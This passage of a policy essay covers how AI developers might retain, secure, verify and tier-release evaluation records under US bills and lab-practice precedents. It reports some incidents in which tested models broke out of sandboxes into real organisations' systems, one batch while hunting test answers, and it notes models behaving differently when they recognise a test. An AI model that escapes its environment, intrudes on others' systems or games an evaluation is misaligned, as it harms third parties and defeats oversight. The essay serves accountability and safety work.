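Like the state laws, the bill would let developers redact what they publish but make them keep the redacted information, in this case for at least five years from publication. It would require them to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, which the state laws do not require. This new official would also receive incident reports and license outside assessors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The government's copy would prevent a developer from quietly losing or rewriting a redacted passage. Breaking this part of the bill could cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately.

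Large developers would also have to pay for a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in them. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, and would be entitled to see all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for that purpose, without redactions. But the developer could make the auditor work on site and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These restrictions make sense for a transcript that would help somebody build a weapon. They also mean that if the developer later deleted the transcripts, the auditor might have no evidence of what they contained beyond its own report.

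The bill would require the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as "a frontier model of such developer is deployed", plus five years. Read literally, this refers to any of the developer's frontier models, so a developer that always has a frontier model deployed would have to keep every audit report indefinitely. The bill has no similar rule for the records that the auditor examined.

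The provision that comes closest to preserving actual evidence applies to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and report at least every six months. Both the developer and the organisation would have to keep each report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years, and show them to the Under Secretary or the Attorney General on request. Transcripts the organisation relied on would very plausibly count as supporting materials, but transcripts it never asked for probably would not.

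The bill sets no daily fine for violating this record-keeping duty. Its list of subsections that carry the fine omits subsection (l), on record-keeping, but includes subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up for copies of reports and so gives a developer nothing to violate. The drafters may have picked the wrong letter. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, but an order is of little use once the files are gone. The committees could easily correct the list, and it would be worth doing before the bill goes any further.

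The Under Secretary could also order a special assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, a power found in none of the other American texts. To recheck findings about an old model, officials would need the test items and settings, the transcripts or the model itself, but the bill does not directly require developers to keep any of these.

All the American texts use the same basic threshold for a frontier model, more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The U.S. House bill would let the Under Secretary raise this number but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, the records of those models' tests will fall outside the rules.

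### Transcripts that never entered a document

A duty to keep redacted text preserves only what was first written into a document for publication. In Anthropic's DNA-fragment test, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one pathogen. If Anthropic had named that pathogen and then blacked out the name, SB 53 would require the company to keep the name for five years. The redaction rule does not cover the designs, the transcripts or the automatic grader's marks, because they were never in the text, even though anyone regrading the test would need them.

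The rule also gives developers a reason to write vague reports. A developer that redacts part of a frank, detailed report must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version, while one that writes a bland summary from the start has nothing to redact and therefore nothing to keep. The bland summary may well comply, since the state laws require only summaries of risk assessments. The federal bill partly closes this loophole for its six-monthly assessment reports, because the licensed organisation writes them and the bill treats material moved to a confidential annex as redacted.

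Ordinary American law helps somewhat. Federal courts can penalise a company that fails to preserve electronic evidence once it should have expected a lawsuit, and it is a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation. But these rules depend on somebody expecting a dispute. If a developer routinely deletes all its test logs after 90 days, and the first sign of trouble appears a year later, it has probably done nothing unlawful. Outsiders might never learn that the logs had existed unless an employee raised the matter, and SB 53 protects some employees who do.

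Developers probably have their own reasons to keep most records most of the time. A legal duty is useful mainly for the exceptions, such as a transcript showing that staff had seen a danger and played it down, because ordinary commercial incentives to keep such records are weakest.

### A model that OpenAI never released

Several of these duties begin only when a developer deploys a model, so they don't cover models that fail their tests. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company shelved in September 2026. It did badly on tests that were not dangerous-capability tests in the narrow sense, but a company preparing a release would normally have run both kinds, and the same retention rules would apply to both.

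In California, a developer must publish a report on a model when it deploys it. OpenAI did not deploy GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, so it had no report to publish and nothing to retain under the redaction rule. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These might have covered the model if OpenAI's staff were using it, but a summary would not have preserved the tests. The EU Code's ten-year retention period starts when a model goes on the market, so it never starts for a shelved model. New York's amended law will work much like California's.

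The signed New York version imposed its duties "before deploying" a model, and it defined deployment to include the developer's own use, except for purposes such as training, developing or evaluating the model. If OpenAI had used GPT-6.1 Astra for ordinary work inside the company, such as customer support, the duty to record and keep the tests would arguably have applied. It would not have applied if OpenAI had only trained and tested the model. The amendment narrowed the definition to making a model available to third parties, so internal use no longer counts.

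The FRONTIER Act would do somewhat better, because its audits and assessments apply to the developer and do not depend on each release. The licensed organisation would have to consider risks from internal use. It could also examine how the developer decided what to deploy, including a decision to deploy nothing. Some records of a shelved model might then be kept as supporting materials, but only if the organisation had looked at them.

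OpenAI may well have kept everything, but if the law protects only the records of released models, the records it guarantees will mostly be of tests that models passed, or at least passed well enough. Those records are a poor sample for judging whether the tests work. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within two months. Anyone who wanted to know whether the company had fixed the problem or changed the test would need the records of both models.

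The obvious remedy is to start the record-keeping duty when the developer runs the test. Developers would object, with some justification, that they test unfinished versions constantly and can't archive every trial run forever. The signed New York text already set a sensible limit by covering only tests used in an assessment that the law or the developer's own protocol required. Legislators could keep that limit and apply it to any test that informed a decision to release a model, hold it back or change its safeguards.

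### Good Laboratory Practice

Regulators of chemicals and drugs faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Companies tested their own products or paid laboratories to do so, and officials mostly saw only the finished reports. Investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest American testing firms, had fabricated results. Partly in response, American agencies issued the Good Laboratory Practice rules, which govern how laboratories conduct and record safety studies.

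The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies its version to studies under the main federal law on toxic chemicals. Laboratories must keep all the raw data, including worksheets, notes and records of original observations, that are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report". They must also keep correspondence about how to interpret the data. Under section 792.195 of the EPA's regulations, they must archive these records for at least ten years after the relevant testing rule takes effect, whether or not anyone publishes the study. If a company is seeking clearance for a new chemical, the minimum is instead five years after it submits the results.

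Good Laboratory Practice starts from the study, and a stranger should be able to rebuild the report from the archive. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act take almost the reverse approach, starting from the published document and protecting only the parts missing from it. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent of raw data would be the transcripts, item-level grades and settings, and the correspondence would include the debate over how to interpret a chemist's score of 0 for the model. For longer studies, laboratories must also keep a reserve sample of the substance they tested. The closest equivalent would be the weights of the tested model version, which none of the American AI texts requires anyone to keep.

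The EPA's inspectors may examine and copy the records. If a laboratory refuses, the EPA will not treat its data as reliable evidence that a chemical is safe. This sanction would suit the regulation of AI developers because it requires neither proof of bad intent nor a long court case. A developer that could not produce the transcripts behind a reassuring score would lose the right to rely on it.

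The Food and Drug Administration's version also covers abandoned products. If a company never submits a study to support an application, the laboratory must still keep the records for at least two years after it completes or discontinues the study. Two years is short, but a rule like this would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra.

The comparison has limits. Records kept under Good Laboratory Practice can show that a laboratory did what it reported, but a well-documented test can still measure the wrong thing. The data these laboratories keep are also less dangerous. Ten years of rats' body weights would be of little use to a thief, while an archive of successful cyberattacks or pathogen designs would be a serious target for as long as it existed. A ten-year rule for AI developers would therefore need exceptions for the most hazardous outputs. The EPA's rules offer a precedent, since they let laboratories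 discard fragile specimens once these are too degraded to evaluate, and the EPA can release a company in writing from keeping other physical samples. A regulator could likewise approve the destruction of a particular hazardous output, rather than leaving the decision to the company whose test produced it.

The EPA's rules also require that, if a testing laboratory goes out of business, its raw data go to the archives of the company that sponsored the study and the EPA receive written notice. Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended law has a rule for what happens to the records of an AI developer that closes.

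## Storing closed records so that they are neither stolen nor altered

A developer that keeps its evaluation records for ten years also has to guard them for ten years. Good data management makes this harder in one respect, because an archive that gathers dangerous results in one place, labels them and attaches grades showing which ones worked is as convenient for a thief as for a later checker.

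### The archive as a target

A leak does more damage the more records a developer keeps, and becomes more likely the longer it keeps them. If an archive had a 1% chance of a breach each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach would be about 5% over five years and nearly 10% over ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). The obvious response is to keep less, which is often good advice for confidential data.

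Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 is a strong argument against doing so here. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own stored transcripts, reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the day after it started, it had found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest case dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

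The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later put the total at four cases, after scanning about 481 million transcripts. The fourth case dated from January but came to light only in August. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 90 days, the transcript of that case would have been gone by then.

These transcripts also show that a record can be more dangerous than its label suggests. In four of the runs, the model extracted login credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. The test scenario concerned a fictional company, so anyone sorting the logs by scenario would have filed them as harmless exercises.

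### Who can open the records

The first defence is to split the archive by sensitivity into separate stores, each with its own machines, passwords and administrators. This may make a leak somewhere slightly more likely, because there are more stores to look after, but a thief who gets into one store does not get the rest. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, makes this kind of separation its central principle. It deals with protecting the techniques that make AI systems better, and part of an evaluation record, notably the notes on elicitation, contains such techniques.

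Within each store, a person should get access to particular records for a stated purpose and a limited time. For the most sensitive material, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require two people to act together. The store should log every reading in a file that readers cannot edit, and somebody has to review the log. If an analyst opens 400 transcripts of pathogen designs in one evening, for example, a colleague should ask why, even though there may be a good reason.

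One measure they list for tracing leaks is to plant a different false detail in each copy of a document and see which version turns up outside the organisation. This would harm an evaluation archive by making its records inaccurate, so a developer should plant false details only in reading copies and leave the originals unaltered.

The team that ran a test should not have sole charge of the test's records, because a later check that goes badly may embarrass the team. A separate keeper, such as a records office that reports to the board, can hold the files and refuse requests to change them. The keeper does not need to be able to read them. If the files are encrypted and other people hold the keys, neither side can misuse the archive alone.

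Encryption also adds a risk of losing the records, since an encrypted file is useless without its key. To guard against this, a developer can split the key into five shares, any three of which open the archive. Two dishonest employees with one share each then cannot open it, and the developer can lose two shares without losing the records. If the company closes, whoever takes over the files will also need three of the shares.

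Encrypting each of the most hazardous outputs with its own key makes approved destruction easier, because destroying every copy of the key makes every backup of that output unreadable. A thief might copy encrypted files now and wait for a way to read them, so records that must stay secret for a decade need encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

### How much security the archive needs

RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced them after interviews with 32 experts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the levels to techniques with help from 20 experts, and the measures below come from their version. Each level includes the measures of all lower levels.

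| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal sensitivity labels; no removable storage |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their ordinary operations | Two-person access; write-once storage for critical records |
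| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Complete isolation from outside networks; no remote work |

These levels are based on expert judgement rather than measured rates of theft. The experts also thought that amateurs could exploit some common weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, so an archive with elaborate defences would still be easy to steal from if its administrators were careless.

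Level 5 is still largely a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, is meant to help AI developers become able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The level is meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival could use them to copy the model. Evaluation transcripts would therefore qualify even if they contained nothing about weapons.

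An archive is much easier to steal than the model it describes, so giving it the same security level may not be enough. RAND noted in 2024 that the weights of the most capable models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose capping the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out, but a 200-kilobyte transcript, roughly the length of a short book, would take a fifth of a second. An employee could also memorise the important paragraph without copying the file.

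Model weights are worth more than an evaluation archive to a thief who has the computers to run them, because a stolen model can answer new questions, while the archive holds only the answers that testers obtained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2. A lower level is probably also fine for much of an evaluation archive, such as the settings and overall scores.

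The developer should protect the small store of working attacks and weapon designs at the model's security level or higher. It should keep that protection in place after it retires the model or publishes its weights, because the attacks and designs would still work. The experts disagreed sharply about security measures that slow researchers down, but such measures should be less disruptive here than elsewhere, because hardly anyone needs to consult a file of pathogen designs for ordinary work.

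### Showing that nobody has changed a record

To let outsiders check that the developer itself has not altered the records, which security measures alone cannot prove, the developer can publish a hash of each file on the day of the test. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and if the formula is sound, nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string or create a second file that matches it. Years later, anyone who sees the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

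Anthropic (2026) already does this with software flaws that its models have found but it cannot yet describe publicly. On 2 November 2026 its ledger listed 7,349 hashes, one for each finding. Before Anthropic notifies the software's maintainers, the public sees only the hash and a date. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and the kind of flaw, and people can check the details it publishes against the hash. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list, marked as withdrawn.

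A single hash of an entire evaluation would be awkward, because a checker would need the entire evaluation to recompute it. A hash tree avoids this. The invented test described earlier, with 200 questions asked ten times each, leaves 2,000 transcripts. The developer's software builds the tree as follows:

1. It computes a hash of each transcript and adds 48 blank entries, which brings the total to 2,048, or 2¹¹.
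2. It joins the hashes in pairs and computes a new hash of each pair, which leaves 1,024.
3. It repeats this until, after 11 rounds of pairing, one hash remains. This is called the root, and the developer publishes it.

If a regulator later asks for transcript 731, the developer hands over that transcript and the 11 hashes that the software paired with it, round by round, when building the tree. The regulator hashes the transcript, combines the result with the first of the 11, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the eleventh combination gives the published root, the transcript is the one that the developer had when the root was published. With hashes as long as those in Anthropic's ledger, the proof takes up 704 bytes, and the other 1,999 transcripts stay closed. The proof grows very slowly as transcripts are added, so a tree of 481 million would need only 29 hashes.

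The software should add a long random number to each transcript before hashing it. Otherwise, if the neighbouring transcript contains only a one-letter answer to a known question, somebody could hash all the possible answers and see which one matches. The developer has to keep the random numbers with the records.

A hash tree still works after the developer destroys a hazardous transcript, because the transcript's hash stays in place and the remaining transcripts can still be verified. A tree would also make the EU Code's required random samples more trustworthy. If the developer had already published the root, the AI Office could draw the sample numbers itself, and the developer could not swap an awkward transcript for a better one.

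### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash proves that a file existed by the time the developer published the hash, which may be later than the date written beside it. Anthropic states that the dates in its ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A developer that wants outsiders to trust the date should send the root hash to a regulator or another independent body on the day of the test.

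A hash also proves nothing about files left out of the tree. A developer could run a test five times, keep only the most reassuring run and publish a valid root for it. Software that numbers and hashes every run automatically would make this harder, especially if an outsider could compare the number of runs with the computing bills.

Even a thorough examination of authentic records can miss what falls outside its scope. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July. Many of the key events happened that week, so the limit may have been sensible, but hashing that week's logs could not show what the models had done in June. Anthropic made a better arrangement, agreeing to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of its own incidents.

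A hash also does not make a record's contents true. In Anthropic's three cases, the prompt contained the false statement that the model had no internet access. Hashing those transcripts the same day would have preserved the mistake.

### Test material in training data

Evaluation records can also leak into training data. Somebody may post the questions online, where a web crawler collects them for training, or a developer may train a new model on old transcripts without noticing that they include test runs. A model trained on these records may then reproduce answers that it could not have worked out.

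In the invented test, the alarm threshold was 65%. Suppose a new model would score 55% on questions it had not seen, but 50 of the 200 questions and their answers were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score rises to (150 × 0.55 + 50) ÷ 200, or about 66%, and the developer raises an alarm over a capability that the model may not have. A model that has learned to recognise the test might instead behave more cautiously in it than elsewhere, and so look safer than it is. Training on successful transcripts could also teach a model the dangerous skill that the test was meant to measure.

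SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, the shared ones have probably leaked. However, a developer that hosts the model receives every question SecureBio sends to it, so the private questions stay private only if the developer keeps them out of its training data.

Developers should exclude the whole archive from training by default. To search new training data for test material without showing that material to the training team, they can also hash short passages from both and look for matches. This catches exact copies but not paraphrases or translations, so it reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for private questions.

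### AI agents with access to the archive

An employee who isn't allowed to open a transcript could still learn some of its contents by asking an internal AI assistant that can read it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about tools that cross internal barriers in this way. An assistant should have no more access than the person using it, and general-purpose assistants should have no access to the most sensitive store.

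Nobody can search 481 million transcripts by hand, so a complete ban on automated reading would go too far. A developer could instead run the search program inside the store, without a network connection, and let it output only the ID numbers of suspicious transcripts for an authorised person to open.

The model being tested may itself search for the records. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they had correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions, and a later article in Fortune (2026) described them searching its datasets for answers. OpenAI attributed the attack to the models' pursuit of a solution to the test, and no human thief was involved.

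Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models as insider threats but leave defences specific to such models for later versions of their standard. Meanwhile, developers should at least keep answer keys on systems that the test environment cannot reach and never let an agent edit or delete the logs of its own tests.

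## Sorting records by the harm their release could do

A developer that splits its archive by sensitivity needs a rule for sorting the records. Giving each evaluation a single label is too crude, because one evaluation can produce a harmless score, a moderately sensitive list of questions and a working attack, and a cautious archivist will restrict all three as tightly as the attack. Similarly, according to RAND's *Defining a New Paradigm for Government Secrecy* (2015), American intelligence agencies often give a finished analysis the highest classification of any of its sources, even when no reader could identify that source and public information supports the same conclusion.

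A developer can avoid this by splitting each record into parts and assigning each part to a release tier, which determines who may see it. Four tiers are probably enough: the public; registered researchers, whose identity and employer have been checked; government bodies and appointed evaluators; and the developer's own authorised staff.

### How true information does harm

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general approach whose details a capable reader could work out. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already known, which makes it more likely that somebody will use it.

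Evaluation records can contain all of these. The designs from Anthropic's DNA-fragment test are a data hazard, and one sentence on how testers got round a model's refusals may be an idea hazard. A headline about a model being exceptionally good at planning a certain kind of attack is an attention hazard, although it contains no instructions. For example, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme.

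Bostrom points out that clumsy secrecy also attracts attention, because an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. A developer should therefore describe withheld records in broad, dull terms. The public needs no more detail than "three transcripts on pathogen design", and naming the pathogen would show an attacker where to look.

### Four questions about each part

For each part of the record, a reviewer should answer four questions in writing:

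1. What does it add to what people can already find, or get from other models?
2. Who could do harm with it, and what else would they need?
3. Which defenders need it, and could they manage with less?
4. Can the developer undo the release if it turns out to be a mistake?

On the first question, Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece matters more when few others are missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most. That piece may be practical know-how rather than a result. A transcript of a model correcting a failed laboratory procedure could therefore be more dangerous than one of a model reciting a published genome. If anyone can download another model that gives the same help, releasing the transcript adds little risk.

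The answer to the second question depends on how many potential attackers there are and how skilled they are. A well-funded state laboratory can probably rediscover an easy step, so publishing it hardly helps the laboratory, but the same step may stop an amateur completely. Lewis and colleagues conclude that easily discovered information can be safe to share when the likely attackers are few and expert, but risky when they are many and unskilled. AI models plausibly add to the number of unskilled attackers, since a model can supply much of the skill an amateur lacks.

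The reviewer also has to name the harm. A Pentagon manual described in FAS's *Pentagon Manual Urges Precision in Classifying Information* (2013) lets officials classify information only if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to cause "identifiable or describable damage". *What should be classified?*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, sets a stricter test. It supports secrecy only if secrecy reduces what adversaries can learn and the withheld information would be new to them, improve their decisions, and lead to decisions that do harm. Withholding a record on the grounds that "biology is sensitive" would fail both tests.

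That study concerned a database whose entries were mostly unclassified but might reveal more in combination. The same can happen with evaluation records, so after sorting the parts, somebody should read everything in each tier together. For instance, a list of questions and a separate list of which answers were correct might each look harmless but together make a manual.

| Part of the record | What its release could add | Who else needs it | Usual starting tier |
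|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Little, apart from attention to a capable model | Legislators, customers, the public | Public |
| Method summary | Little, if it leaves out the tasks | Anyone judging the score | Public |
| Test items | A list of the steps that experts find hard | Other testers | Registered researchers |
| Transcripts | Worked answers, which the grades sort into right and wrong | Anyone regrading the test | Government and appointed evaluators |
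| Elicitation methods | Ways to get more out of this model and perhaps others | Testers who would otherwise underrate a model | Registered researchers if general, government and appointed evaluators if specific |
| Safeguard weaknesses | A way past the filters that anyone with an account can try | Engineers at this developer and its rivals | Government and appointed evaluators, until fixed |

These are only starting points, and the four answers can move a part up or down. Safeguard weaknesses deserve particular care because an attacker needs little else to use them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and probe its safety classifiers learn bypass strategies that would help adversaries if leaked.

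### Commercial secrets

A developer can use the term "information hazard" to hide a commercial motive. Bostrom's typology includes both the risk that an enemy obtains a weapon and the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's secrets, which it calls an "intellectual property hazard". A developer could therefore truthfully say that it had withheld a method as an information hazard when it feared only its competitors.

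The form that records each decision should therefore have separate boxes for misuse risk and commercial harm, and the reviewer should justify each independently. One useful check is whether the developer would still withhold the material if every competitor already had it; if not, the reason is commercial.

The two reasons should also lead to different restrictions. Misuse risk can justify keeping a record from almost everyone, while commercial harm can justify keeping it from the public and from researchers who might work for a rival, but not from a regulator or an appointed evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Commercial restrictions should also expire sooner, since a prompting technique that gives a company an advantage this year may be widely known by next year.

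Embarrassment fits neither category. An article summarised by InterPARES Trust (2017), an archives research project, distinguishes secrecy that protects national security from political secrecy, which serves somebody's advantage, and from bureaucratic secrecy, the unthinking habit of withholding things. Bureaucratic secrecy is probably the most common risk at a developer, because a busy employee who withholds a file by default seldom gets into trouble for it.

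### An invented biology test in four tiers

Suppose the invented test with 200 questions and a score of 62% was about laboratory work with viruses, and the developer also gave the model 40 long tasks to carry out as an agent.

The developer publishes the score, its 55% to 69% interval, the 65% alarm threshold, the model version, the numbers of questions and attempts, the grading method and the decision that followed. It also publishes a few sample questions about a harmless virus and the number of items in each closed tier.

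Registered researchers also get 150 questions on ordinary techniques, with the model's answers and grades. Textbooks cover these techniques, so the misuse risk is slight, and a virologist who reads the answers might well find mistakes in the answer key. The questions aren't published because they would end up in training data and spoil the test. The developer should record that reason as test security, because calling it misuse risk would exaggerate the danger.

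The other 50 questions concern what makes some viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Government and appointed evaluators receive these questions, along with 37 of the agent transcripts, a prompting method that raised the score from 48% to 62%, and wording that got past one of the filters. McCaslin and colleagues likewise recommend giving an independent third party the sensitive details that a developer leaves out of its model report. The company's lawyers want to keep the prompting method internal because a rival could copy it. The reviewer records this as a commercial reason, so registered researchers don't receive the method but the evaluators still do.

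In the three remaining transcripts, graders judged the output close to a complete and workable design. The developer keeps these transcripts internal, encrypts each with a separate key, and tells the government that they exist.

The best justification for a company keeping a record that it considers too dangerous to give a government laboratory is that every additional copy is another target. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert's warning that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even when officials share it only with those who need to know. An official could still read a transcript on the developer's premises without taking a copy. The internal tier should be nearly empty in any case, because it is also where a company would most like to put a transcript that makes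 it look bad.

The tier for registered researchers may be the hardest to set up. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biology questions models refuse, proposes a similar division. Harmless content would be available to everyone, a more sensitive class would be open to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and models would refuse to give the most dangerous class to nearly everyone. It notes that neighbouring fields have systems for verifying users by their institution, but that nobody has deployed them systematically for AI biosecurity. Anthropic already vets the organisations that use Mythos, so it could start with those organisations.

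### A break-even calculation

Releasing part of a record makes sense if the benefit exceeds the added chance of an attack multiplied by the damage the attack would do. In an invented example, publishing the 50 sensitive questions and their answers would bring benefits worth $20 million, mostly by helping defenders and exposing grading errors, and an attack would cause $50 billion of damage. Publication is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an attack by less than 20 ÷ 50,000, or 0.04 percentage points.

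The developer could also release the questions only to registered researchers. Suppose this keeps $15 million of the benefit and cuts the added risk to a twentieth.

| Added chance of an attack if published | Net value of publishing | Net value of releasing to registered researchers | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | +$17.5 million | +$14.9 million | Publish |
| 0.1% | −$30 million | +$12.5 million | Registered researchers |
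| 1% | −$480 million | −$10 million | A tighter tier |

The answer depends almost entirely on the probabilities in the first column, which nobody can measure. The scheme by Atanda and colleagues, which RAND's biosecurity centre designed for its own research, has reviewers score likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5 and look up the result in a grid. All three probabilities would get the lowest likelihood score. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise more direct calculations for very unlikely but very severe events.

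Adding a middle tier makes precise estimates less important. With these numbers, publishing is best when the estimate is below about 0.01%, and release to registered researchers is best from there up to 0.6%. The top of that range is nearly sixty times the bottom, so two experts could disagree by a factor of ten and still choose the same tier. Weak vetting narrows the range. If there is a 10% chance that a registered researcher's copy ends up online, the risk of releasing to researchers is at least a tenth of the risk of publishing, and the upper limit drops from 0.6% to 0.3% or less.

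Uncertainty also favours caution. If the reviewer thinks that 0.005% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.5%, which is a hundred times the lower estimate and half the higher one. The expected cost of publishing would then be about $231 million. Because the developer can't take back a published record, it should start with a tighter tier when the estimates vary this much and set a date to reconsider opening the record.

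### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt at such a decision began in autumn 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each led experiments in which altered H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details others would need to repeat the work. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the advice was not binding, but that both journals held the papers back.

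The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

The members disagreed mainly about the facts. The majority thought the mutations in Fouchier's paper did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the data were "not immediately enabling". The minority concluded from the same manuscript that the data were immediately and directly enabling. They also doubted that health officials could use the results soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread.

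In April the director of the NIH endorsed the board's advice, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. The Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, but it soon granted a licence, and both papers were published by the end of June.

The board's 18 experts had a classified briefing and still split two to one over a single manuscript, so a developer's reviewers will sometimes disagree as well, and they should record the minority's reasons. The board also lacked a middle tier for sharing sensitive results with people who had a legitimate use for them, which both sides said was critically needed. The majority worried that redaction would look like withholding health information from other countries and damage cooperation against the virus. With a working system for sharing the details with those countries'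 health officials, the December advice might have survived.

The board considered the papers only after Fouchier had presented his work at a conference in Malta, and the dispute made both experiments famous. A developer should assign provisional tiers before a test starts, when there is nothing to leak and nobody knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

### Lists and judgement

American policy on dual-use research (research that can serve both good and harmful ends) has alternated between fixed lists and broad judgement. The government issued its first general policy the day before the NSABB announced its H5N1 votes. Under the early rules, officials reviewed only work that involved both a pathogen on a short list and one of seven kinds of experiment. Further policies followed in 2014, 2017 and 2024. Atanda and colleagues note that the board later acknowledged that the earlier policies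 had covered only a small fraction of the relevant work.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful, until a new policy was ready. The White House approved that policy on 20 July 2026. The new policy replaces the 2024 one, bans federal funding for the most dangerous work, requires everyone involved to attest that a project is not in a banned category, and sets up an independent review body, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

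The policy mostly governs which experiments get federal money, and ASPR says it is not meant to impede publication, so it gives AI developers no tiers for sorting their records. It probably doesn't cover a company that tests its own model with its own money and does no laboratory work, although Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that it may affect some privately funded research.

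Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, prefer clear rules and propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for new data that could teach AI models dangerous skills. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 4 covers measurements of what makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Controls rise from logged access at level 1 to identity checks, approval of each use and, at level 4, advance screening of users. At the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to a secure facility that holds the data and receive only checked results.

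Some evidence supports this. When developers left certain viral data out of the training of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary, and say they would need to revise them if models can learn the same skills from sequences alone.

The levels do not transfer directly to evaluation records, because they rank data by what a model could learn from it, while the main danger of a transcript is what a person could do with it. The levels are still attractive because the type of data determines the level, so a reviewer needs less judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment. Their own draft definitions use the same phrase, though they want an expert board to replace it with specific viruses,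 data types and quantities.

A developer could use a list to set the least restrictive tier allowed for each record, and let reviewers use their judgement to choose a stricter one. For example, any transcript containing level 4 data would start in the tier for government and appointed evaluators, and a reviewer could tighten access but not loosen it alone. This would catch obvious cases quickly and leave experts more time for unusual ones.

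### What withholding costs defenders and the public

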